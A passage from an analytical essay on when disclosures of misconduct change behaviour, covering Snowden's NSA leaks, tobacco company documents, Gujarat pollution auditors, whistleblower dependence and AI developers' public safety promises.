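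A little over three months after that ruling, the Guardian published Snowden's document, which ordered a Verizon company to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls, including local ones. The government then admitted the order was part of a wider programme. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued six days after publication.

In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), three Second Circuit judges decided that the ACLU had standing. The order covered every customer, so the ACLU no longer had to guess whether its records had been collected. The government objected that nobody had shown that an analyst ever looked at those records. The judges answered that collecting them was an injury in itself if the law didn't allow it. They also wrote that Americans first learned of the programme in June 2013, although USA Today had already reported on it.

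The order might have been less useful if the government had refused to confirm it was genuine. In a 2022 case about a secret CIA prison in Poland, the Supreme Court let the government keep refusing to confirm something that newspapers and a European court had described in detail.

Standing only entitles a plaintiff to a hearing. The ACLU lost in the trial court in December 2013, 11 days after a judge in Washington reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*. The government had relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The ACLU won on appeal in May 2015, when the Second Circuit held that the section did not allow the government to collect everyone's records. But the judges declined to order an immediate halt to the collection, partly because Congress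 was already debating a new law.

### How bulk collection ended

Barack Obama had restricted the programme in January 2014, before Congress or the appeal court acted. NSA analysts would start with a suspicious phone number, look up everyone in contact with it, then those people's contacts, and then *their* contacts. Obama cut the three steps to two and required a judge to agree that the first number was suspicious. If each phone had been in contact with 100 others, with no overlap, two steps would reach about 10,000 phones and three about a million. However, the NSA kept collecting phone records.

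Congress was slower. The House passed a bill in May 2014, but some of its original backers had abandoned it because it no longer ended bulk collection. That November, a stronger Senate bill got 58 of the 60 votes it needed.

By the following spring, Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015, and the appeal court had ruled against the programme on May 7. Supporters could hope to renew Section 215 unchanged before the ruling, but doing so afterwards would have left the programme on very weak legal ground. Section 215 lapsed on June 1, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, according to the ACLU. The ban took effect after a 180-day transition, as midpage's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* explains. From then on the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order tied to a particular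 suspect.

It's hard to say how much of this the ruling caused, since it came less than four weeks before the deadline and 58 senators had wanted to move forward before it. But the leak led to both the lawsuit and the bills.

The conduct did fall, though less quickly than a ban suggests. The NSA still received more than 534 million call records in 2017, from orders aimed at 40 targets. It shut down this smaller programme in 2019, after receiving records it had no right to, and Congress let the authority expire in 2020. Some of the collection may also have shifted to other sources. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in 2024, the NSA's director acknowledged that the agency bought some records of Americans' internet use from commercial sellers, which requires no court order.

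### Why Section 702 survived

Snowden's documents also showed how the NSA used Section 702 to get emails and other messages from companies such as Google and Facebook. Congress still renewed Section 702 in 2018 for six years. In December 2023 its leaders put a four-month extension into an $886 billion defence bill, and Reason's *Congress Renews Warrantless Digital Spying Program* (2023) reports that only 34 senators supported removing the extension. In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for another two years. A proposal to require a warrant before officials searched the collected material for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

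Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, the first time Congress had missed a deadline for it since 2008 (Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves on national security*). Congress had already extended the deadline twice in April while it argued over privacy protections (The Washington Times, 2026). Donald Trump then picked Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democrats refused to support another extension while Pulte was in line for the job, and the House rejected one by 198 votes to 218 (AP, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). The lapse had little to do with a leak 13 years earlier.

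Even then the collection continued, because the law allows it until the surveillance court's latest one-year approval runs out. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives that date as March 17, 2027. As of November 18, 2026, Congress hadn't settled whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

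The same leak therefore helped to end one programme and left the other running. This is partly because the phone order covered every customer, so any of them could prove an injury. Section 702 surveillance targets individual foreigners, and the leaked documents didn't show which Americans had been talking to them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, came closest to overcoming this problem. It argued that it communicates with so many people abroad that the NSA must have copied some of its traffic, and in 2017 an appeal court let the case go ahead. Four years later the same court dismissed it because the government's defence would have required revealing state secrets.

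The phone programme was also much easier to give up. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The same board considered Section 702 valuable. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, told the Senate that well over half the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing came from Section 702. He wanted the law renewed, and outsiders can't check his claim, but members of Congress from both parties have acted as if they believe it.

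The deadlines didn't carry the same threat either. In 2015 the surveillance court's latest order for the phone programme expired on the same day as Section 215 itself, so missing the deadline put the collection at immediate risk. When Section 702 lapsed, surveillance under it still had nine months of court approval left. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* cites testimony by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in the messages collected. Blocking a renewal gives opponents little bargaining power if the programme continues anyway.

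I think value matters most, because the other two differences partly follow from it. Congress deliberately wrote the nine-month cushion into the law, and it would probably have found a way to keep a programme it thought essential even if the courts had ruled against the programme.

Some conduct under Section 702 has changed. According to Reason, the FBI searched the database more than 3.3 million times in 2021, including improper searches about protesters and politicians. After new rules and criticism from the surveillance court, the government reported about 5,500 searches about Americans in 2024, though it had also changed how it counted them. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) says that Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024, and that supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the numbers. The count may also miss some searches. In March 2026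 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The government still hadn't published that ruling in late October, more than a month after the legal deadline.

The surveillance targets foreigners, who can't vote in American elections, but Europeans had some leverage. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, filed a complaint against Facebook within weeks of Snowden's leak. In 2015 his case led the European Union's highest court to strike down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The court struck down the replacement in 2020, citing Section 702. Thousands of companies relied on these transfers, and in October 2022 Joe Biden ordered the agencies to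 limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and created a body to review Europeans' complaints. It is very hard to tell from outside whether the agencies now collect less.

### Companies that could act alone

Technology companies could respond to Snowden's disclosures without waiting for Congress. In October 2013 the Washington Post used his documents to report that the NSA and its British counterpart were tapping the private cables that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centres. Google was already encrypting that traffic and sped up the work, and Yahoo promised to do the same. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way it said it could not undo for the police. By April 2016 WhatsApp had encrypted the messages of a billion users so that even the company couldn't read them.

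James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said that month that Snowden had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. He was complaining and had reason to exaggerate the damage, but he also had access to the NSA's projections. Encryption makes collection harder whether or not officials want to change or people stay outraged. But it usually doesn't hide who is talking to whom, and Section 702 still obliges companies to hand over whatever they can read.

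The companies had a commercial motive, since foreign customers could move to other suppliers. Many of their engineers were also furious, and nobody has separated the effects of the two motives. The cable tapping seems to have been news to the companies, so the case is better evidence about leverage than about the effect of disclosing facts that are already known.

### What the tobacco companies knew

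By the 1990s most people knew that smoking was dangerous. The US Surgeon General had announced in 1964 that it caused lung cancer, and cigarette packets had carried warnings since 1966. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to 25% in 1997, so the health information did change smokers' behavior, but it had much less effect on the companies' conduct.

Public knowledge of the risks even helped the tobacco companies in court. When smokers sued, the companies argued that the smokers had known the risks and chosen to smoke anyway, and juries tended to agree. Smokers brought hundreds of cases over four decades without collecting any damages. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal warning law blocked claims that companies should have warned smokers more clearly after 1969. The ruling still allowed claims of fraud and conspiracy, but to win those a plaintiff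 had to prove what the companies had known and intended.

The proof that the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson knew nicotine was addictive came from its own documents. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the company, secretly copied thousands of pages of them. In May 1994 a box of company documents reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. One was a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". A month before the box arrived, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

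Mississippi sued the tobacco industry that same month to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and most other states followed. Because the plaintiffs were states, the companies couldn't defend themselves by arguing that the plaintiffs had chosen to smoke. State attorneys general also had the money and legal powers for a long fight. The same office later gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a say in OpenAI's restructuring. Minnesota's lawsuit forced the tobacco companies to produce about 35 million pages of documents. Documents from a separate case in California described people aged 14 to 24 as "tomorrow's cigarette business".

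Minnesota's case settled in May 1998, just before the jury was due to deliberate. In November the largest tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, having already settled with the other four. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, take down their billboards, stop using cartoon characters and stop targeting young people.

The documents were only one cause of the settlements. The states also had a new legal theory, and Mississippi would probably have sued without the documents, but the theory alone could not prove fraud. The companies had fought individual smokers for forty years, and they settled with the states once juries were about to see what company executives had written.

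Cigarette sales fell from about 459 billion in 1998 to 411 billion in 1999, and to about 174 billion by 2022, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Much of the first drop was a reaction to price, because the companies added 45 cents to a pack to pass on the cost of the settlement. Smoking among high school students fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, but taxes also rose and anti-smoking campaigns expanded in those years.

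After the settlement, the tobacco companies' billboards came down, but the companies kept marketing in ways it still allowed. Their spending on advertising and promotion more than doubled, from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, mostly on discounts, which the settlement hadn't banned. King and Siegel (2001), in *The Master Settlement Agreement with the Tobacco Industry and Cigarette Advertising in Magazines*, found that advertisements for the brands most popular with teenagers still reached more than 80% of young Americans in 2000. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had engaged in racketeering and were likely to go on deceiving the public.

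The settlement also gave the states a reason to protect the industry, since the payments they received depended on cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that the bond could bankrupt it, and attorneys general from more than thirty states asked the court to accept a smaller one.

The documents have remained useful even as the states' hostility has faded. The companies had to publish them online, and later plaintiffs and researchers have used the university's searchable archive, which now holds millions. In *The Logic of Leaks, reconsidered*, Colvin argues that public access to original documents distinguishes leaks from ordinary news and keeps them politically useful for years. She criticises the journalists who published Snowden's files for not creating such an archive. Colvin worked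 for a foundation that backs whistleblowers, but the tobacco cases support her argument.

### Shaming governments over human rights

Studies of human rights abuses cover many governments at once, including those where criticism achieved nothing.

In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 to see how governments behaved after the United Nations, Amnesty International or the Western press publicly criticised them. Criticised governments often improved political rights, for example by holding elections, but they rarely reduced torture and killings, and some increased them. She suggests that some leaders can change laws more easily than they can control their police, while others use violence to stay in power despite the new elections.

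Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, used news reports to track criticism by more than 400 human rights organisations. Governments' human rights practices improved when these organisations also had a strong presence inside the country, or when other states and international bodies added pressure, but criticism from abroad wasn't enough by itself. This fits the conditional view well, since local groups can organise protests and bring lawsuits, and other governments can withhold benefits.

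One of those things is money. In *The Cost of Shame* (2009), Lebovic and Voeten examined what happened to foreign aid after the UN Commission on Human Rights condemned a government. Aid from international lenders fell substantially, especially from the World Bank, but total aid from individual governments did not. A donor government may want to keep an ally or a trading partner whatever the UN says. Terman makes a similar point about allies who stay quiet. The study shows that public condemnation can cost a government money, but not that the abuses then stopped.

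In these studies, criticism can appear to cause abuses that were coming anyway, because the UN and Amnesty tend to criticise governments whose conduct is bad or getting worse. Criticism also brings more investigators, who find more abuses. Fariss (2014) argues in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* that monitors have become stricter over the decades, so the standard scores hide real improvement. Hafner-Burton's finding that criticism sometimes makes repression worse is therefore less secure than her finding that it seldom brings a clear improvement.

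Krain (2012), in *J'accuse!*, is more optimistic about the worst cases, finding that international criticism tended to reduce the severity of genocides and other mass political killings between 1976 and 2008. Leaders who kill on that scale may fear foreign intervention or prosecution, so this finding doesn't show that shame works without a threat behind it.

### Changes without a sanction

Some people change their conduct even when nobody can punish them. The water suppliers may be one example. Obama may be another, since no court or vote had forced him to restrict the phone programme, though he knew Section 215 would expire the following year.

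The best evidence comes from Kolstad (2013), *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, which studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania after the state began publishing their patients' death rates. Kolstad estimated how much each surgeon stood to lose if patients went elsewhere, and compared this with how much the surgeon improved. Learning that they were doing worse than their colleagues affected surgeons about four times as much as the financial incentive did.

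So leverage isn't always necessary. But surgeons learned something new about themselves from the report cards, and they already wanted their patients to live. An NSA director who considers Section 702 essential, or a cigarette company looking for young customers, already knows about the conduct and wants it to continue. Someone disclosing misconduct in cases like these has more reason to look for a document that a court will accept than for another newspaper to repeat the story.

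## How the discloser's dependence weakens a disclosure

The people most likely to have such a document usually work for the accused or receive money from it. Someone who depends on the accused has reason to say less, say it later and put it more gently. Dependence can help a disclosure when the accused organisation needs the discloser, because it would then lose something by ignoring or punishing her.

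The accused may control several things that a discloser needs:

- Pay. A company can dismiss an employee or stop hiring an auditor.
- Equity. An employee with shares loses money when the disclosure succeeds, even if nobody retaliates. Share prices fell by about 20% on average around the day somebody exposed the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied. At that rate, an employee with $500,000 in shares would lose $100,000.
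- Career. A former employer can refuse a reference or warn others in the industry.
- Access. A business reporter needs executives to return her calls.
- Funding. A research institute may live on grants from the company it studies.
- Legal exposure. The accused may be able to sue over a confidentiality clause, or may hold evidence that the discloser took part.

The wish to avoid legal liability can also lead people to speak. Dyck and colleagues thought it was relevant in 35% of the cases where they knew which employee had exposed a fraud.

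### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on pay comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends the results to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, and with about forty audit firms available, it didn't need any one of them.

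The regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, well below the cost of taking and testing the samples, so some auditors must have skipped samples. Before the experiment began, regulators, auditors and plant owners all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable.

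The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement, which covered the audits for 2009 and 2010:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept him.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
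4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the engineers checked a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

Auditors chosen by the plants they inspected reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors also put 73% of their particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, because a plant that barely passes probably attracts less attention than one that suddenly looks very clean.

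Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's pollution was within a limit. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants that weren't paying them. The reform therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest reports seem to have changed conduct where the regulator was willing to punish violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time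 when they found pollution below one and a half times the limit.

Both groups of plants had the same regulator with the same powers, so the experiment nearly isolates the effect of dependence, but the new arrangement also included the engineers' checks and the bonus for accuracy. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the arrangement depends on the others to work. For instance, an auditor who received a flat fee but faced no checks could also take a bribe. The size of the fall in pollution is also uncertain, since it partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine.

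Everyone involved had known that the audits were unreliable, but nobody had measured how unreliable they were. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluations, lists the convincing figures on false reporting and the regulator's own involvement in the study among the factors that encouraged new approaches to regulating pollution.

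### What a clean report is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much a reader can learn from a dependent source. Suppose half of all firms are in breach of a rule and no auditor invents a breach. An independent auditor who reports 80% of real breaches looks at 100 firms. She reports 40 of the 50 firms in breach and gives clean reports to the remaining 60, including the other 10 in breach. A firm with a clean report from her therefore has a 17% chance of being in breach.

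A dependent auditor reports only 20% of breaches. If 50 of 100 firms are in breach, he reports 10 and gives clean reports to the other 90, of which 40 are in breach. A firm with a clean report from him therefore has a 44% chance of being in breach, only slightly below the 50% a reader would assume without an audit.

If we again assume that auditors never exaggerated pollution, the Gujarat figures imply that at plants that hired their own auditors, about 34% of the readings reported as within the limits were really above them. Under the new arrangement, the share was about 8%.

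Accusations are different because, in the example, a reported breach is always real, whichever auditor reports it. An independent source's accusations can even be less reliable than the dependent auditor's if the source has something to gain. Suppose a rival company reports 80% of real breaches but also accuses 40% of innocent firms. If 50 of 100 firms have breaches, the rival makes 40 true accusations and 20 false ones, so each has a 67% chance of being right. The dependent auditor has a strong reason to keep quiet and rarely accuses anyone, but people should take him seriously when he does.

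Dependence therefore does harm mainly by leading disclosers to stay silent or give false reassurance. This matters for known misconduct because someone who would rather not act can point to a clean report. A board that has heard rumours for years about the company's safety records can answer that the auditors found nothing, without mentioning that the company pays them.

### What happens to people who expose fraud

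Dyck and colleagues tried to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Most of the cases ended in settlements in which the companies admitted nothing. Of the cases that did not come out through the company's own management, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American financial markets, about 7%.

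Among the employees who gave their names, 82% said that the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many told reporters that, given the choice again, they would not speak out. More than a third of the employees hid their identities. There were only 27 employee cases, and some of the people may have had other disputes with their employers. But people who expected the worst retaliation probably stayed silent and so don't appear in the figures.

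When auditors exposed a fraud, they lost the client within months half the time. When somebody else exposed it, the auditor lost the client about 15% of the time. Exposing a fraud also didn't bring auditors significantly more new clients. These companies couldn't undo the exposure by replacing the auditor, but other auditors could see what had happened.

Rewards can offset some of these losses. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards matter most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample, compared with 14% in other industries. The share of suits that courts dismissed or companies settled cheaply was no higher in healthcare, so the rewards don't seem to have led to many more baseless claims.

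Healthcare workers may also feel a stronger duty to speak than workers in other industries, or see more of what executives do. Dyck and colleagues tried to allow for both by comparing healthcare with other regulated industries and adjusting for how many layers of management companies had, and the difference remained. That makes the rewards a likely cause, but a comparison between industries can't prove it. In contrast, they found no evidence that the whistleblower protections Congress passed in 2002 had any effect.

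Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes Heemin Lee's research on companies subject to state laws that offer similar rewards. Lee concluded that such laws can help deter fraud, which would be a more important result than exposing more of it.

A safety net can also reduce dependence, without paying anyone for information. American unemployment benefits replace part of a worker's lost wages, so when benefits are higher, she loses less income if her employer fires her for complaining. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2020) found that large increases in these benefits led employees to file more safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties rose too, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated at companies more likely to retaliate, such as those with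 poor employee relations.

This is strong evidence for the effect of dependence, because a change in benefits gives workers no new information about their workplace. An earlier abstract, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9%. That figure is an extrapolation, since no such law exists. Neither abstract reports whether the workplaces later became safer.

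Fear isn't the only reason people stay silent. Among surveyed Canadian federal employees who hadn't spoken up about mistreatment at work, 45% stayed silent because they feared reprisal and 54% because they thought speaking up wouldn't make a difference, according to the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner's *The Sound of Silence* (2016). A secure income wouldn't help the second group much unless somebody was willing to act on what they said.

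### When the organisation needs the discloser

Near and Miceli predicted that employees who are hard to replace are safer from retaliation. *The Sound of Silence* cites research consistent with this prediction, which found that experienced employees and high performers are more likely to report wrongdoing and that poor performers are more likely to face retaliation. The same complaint can therefore have a better chance of success when a valued employee makes it, though the evidence doesn't show how often such complaints stop the misconduct.

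Outsiders with an established reputation are in a similar position. Half of the financial analysts who exposed frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample already had a top ranking from a leading industry magazine, compared with about 10% of other analysts covering the same companies. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times exposed 10 of the 11 frauds that daily news outlets brought to light. Losing an advertiser or a source does less harm to a large publication than to a small one. When *Fortune* was preparing a critical article about the energy company Enron, three executives flew to New York but failed to talk its editors out of it.

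Independence may not be the whole explanation, since famous analysts and newspapers may also be better at finding fraud, or insiders may prefer to tip them off. Even so, a junior employee with good evidence may do better to give it to someone the company can't easily hurt.

### The case for leaking anonymously

The Australian social scientist Brian Martin argues in *Strategy for public interest leaking* (2015) that employees should often leak anonymously instead of reporting openly. When an employee complains under her own name, her bosses can retaliate, hide the evidence and make the dispute about her. He cites a study in which whistleblowers said 90% of their approaches to official agencies didn't help.

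An anonymous leaker avoids reprisals as long as nobody identifies her. Reporters have to write about the documents rather than about her. She can also stay in her job and leak again if the organisation lies about the first leak. Martin describes a group of Australian officials who worried about fraud in the national health insurance system. They expected their superiors and politicians to do nothing, so they pressured them by regularly leaking information to the press.

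An anonymous leaker still depends on her salary, but her employer can't use that dependence against her in particular. If she owns shares in the company, anonymity doesn't protect their value, and they fall with everyone else's if the leak succeeds.

Anonymity makes a disclosure less credible. Readers can't judge how an anonymous source knows something, or whether she is a worried engineer or a competitor. In the earlier example, those two sources' accusations deserved very different weight. Authentic documents can make up for much of this, but an anonymous account of what someone said at a meeting usually can't. An investigator also can't easily ask an unknown leaker what a document means or what is missing from it.

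Martin accepts that open disclosure is sometimes better. He thinks Edward Snowden made his material more credible by giving his name a few days after the first articles and explaining calmly why he had leaked it. Martin also advises against anonymity when only a few people had the information, and for people who have already complained openly, since they will be the first suspects. Someone who has moved to a safe job has less need to hide and may gain more by speaking openly.

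Martin's argument is plausible, but it relies more on selected cases than on a count of outcomes. He points out that few people have studied such leaks and that successful leakers often remain unknown. Failed leaks are probably even harder to find. Nobody has shown that anonymous leaks stop misconduct more often than signed complaints about the same facts.

### Independence can mean ignorance

People who depend on a company often know the most about its misconduct. An employee sees the false invoices because she processes them, while a regulator may have to search thousands of companies to find one with a problem. Dyck and colleagues found that having inside information made a group about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. Anyone who accepted only independent sources would therefore discard much of the best evidence.

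A breach comes out only if someone finds it and reports it. Suppose an outsider finds 30% of breaches and reports them all, while an insider finds 90% but dares to report only a third of those. Both report 30% of all breaches, so a clean report from either is equally strong evidence that no breach occurred. If the insider had enough protection to report 80% of what she found, she would report 72% of all breaches. Protecting well-informed insiders may therefore be better than replacing them with outsiders.

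Inside knowledge seems to matter less in larger frauds. Its advantage disappeared when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to the frauds with the largest fines and settlements, perhaps because a big enough scandal makes it worthwhile for outsiders to investigate.

The Gujarat auditors lost little knowledge by becoming independent, because measuring pollution follows a standard procedure and each plant visit takes about a day. Duflo and colleagues accept that financial auditors need longer to learn a client's books, and they suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in such cases. But a longer assignment also gives the auditor time to become friendly with the client.

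An independent auditor also needs access to the company it audits. In Gujarat, plants had a legal reason to let auditors in, because a plant that filed no audit risked closure. Even so, about 30% of the plants under the new arrangement filed no report each year, roughly the same share as among the other plants. METR, an external evaluator of AI models, could investigate OpenAI's systems only because OpenAI gave it access.

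## Disclosures about AI developers' broken promises

Outsiders can show that a company has broken a public promise by comparing what it said with what it did. The outcome should then depend mostly on who takes up the complaint and what they can do about it. AI developers have made many public promises about safety, and since late 2024 several have openly departed from them.

### OpenAI's restructuring

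OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019, to attract investors, it created a for-profit company controlled by the non-profit. On December 27, 2024, it published a plan to end that control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would receive shares and fund charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

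Opponents of the plan had no secret to reveal, so they argued that it broke OpenAI's founding promise. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the non-profit's control was essential to the mission. Later that month, more than thirty people, including former staff and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

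On May 5, OpenAI dropped its plan to end its non-profit's control of the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

The attorneys general had much more leverage than anyone who signed the letter. OpenAI's non-profit is a Delaware corporation based in California, and both states' attorneys general supervise what charities do with their assets, so OpenAI needed them not to object. Even a lawsuit they eventually lost could have been very expensive for OpenAI, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its planned investment by as much as $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025.

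It is less clear how much the critics contributed. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta says his office had investigated for a year and a half, which means it started months before OpenAI published the December plan. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the plan, thinks public pressure gave the attorneys general the confidence to take on a very rich opponent. This is plausible, but his part in the campaign may bias his view.

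*The OpenAI Files* came out in June 2025, too late to have caused the reversal. Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled it from legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, notes that the media had already reported much of it, including former executives' doubts about Altman, so it is a fairly pure case of repeating known facts. OpenAI didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment. Nobody has traced any of the later terms to the report, though it may have reduced the amount officials had to read while they were still negotiating.

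Independence from OpenAI didn't fully protect its critics. Later in 2025, OpenAI's lawyers used the Musk lawsuit to subpoena several of them, including the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, for information about their funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing the critics. Answering such a demand can be expensive for a small charity, even one that has done nothing wrong.

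The two attorneys general agreed to a revised restructuring on October 28, 2025. They obtained several things that the December plan had lacked:

- The non-profit can appoint and dismiss the directors of the new company.
- Its mission takes priority over profit in decisions about safety and security.
- A safety committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model.
- The non-profit owns 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and could get more if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years.
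- The attorneys general meet OpenAI's directors and senior staff regularly, and get 21 days' notice of any change that might weaken their oversight.

Bonta also secured a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California, which does nothing for safety but keeps the company within his reach.

Whitmer thinks the public still lost something important. Under the 2019 arrangement, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which the non-profit would have governed for everyone's benefit. Now OpenAI can sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft's rights last until 2032. Whitmer considers the outcome a great improvement on the December plan but in some sense a catastrophe compared with what OpenAI promised in 2015. Judgments of the 2008 surveillance law also depend on what it is compared with.

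The safety committee may also never use its power. In November 2025 it had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff, and they would need courage to block a product worth billions of dollars.

### Promises that nobody could enforce

In 2023 Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Journalists and policy researchers soon complained. Google answered that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available.

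Google published a six-page model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the model's release and two months before general availability, so the complaints may have sped up publication. Critics said the card was thin and left out important results. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking international safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping them.

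Musk's AI company, xAI, had made the same commitments in Seoul. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a model card. Within about a week, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the release, and one called it reckless. They worked for competitors and had a motive to complain, but anyone could check that there was no card. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. The card appeared on August 20, six weeks after the release.

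Some of xAI's customers could have demanded a card sooner. Five days after the release, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, although xAI had not published a card. The department may have privately insisted on seeing the safety results first.

By November 2025, Google and xAI were both publishing model cards on launch day, for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. Embarrassment may have helped, but European Union rules for general-purpose AI models had begun to apply in August, and California had passed a law in September that would soon require a report with every new frontier model. The improvement therefore doesn't show that criticism alone was enough.

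Anthropic's broken promise would have been much harder to keep. In 2023 it pledged to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that policy with one under which it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Critics accused it of abandoning its central safety promise. Anthropic replied that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but competition was always the most likely reason a company would regret such a pledge.

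Anthropic announced the change itself, so critics could only repeat the news and condemn the change. Nine months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

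The company did slow down somewhat. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that it postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. The delay followed a summer of alarming incidents across the industry, so little of it can be attributed to the criticism in February.

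In these three cases, developers did what critics asked within weeks when they only had to publish a document. But criticism didn't restore a promise that might have required Anthropic to stop training while its rivals continued.

### What California's law added

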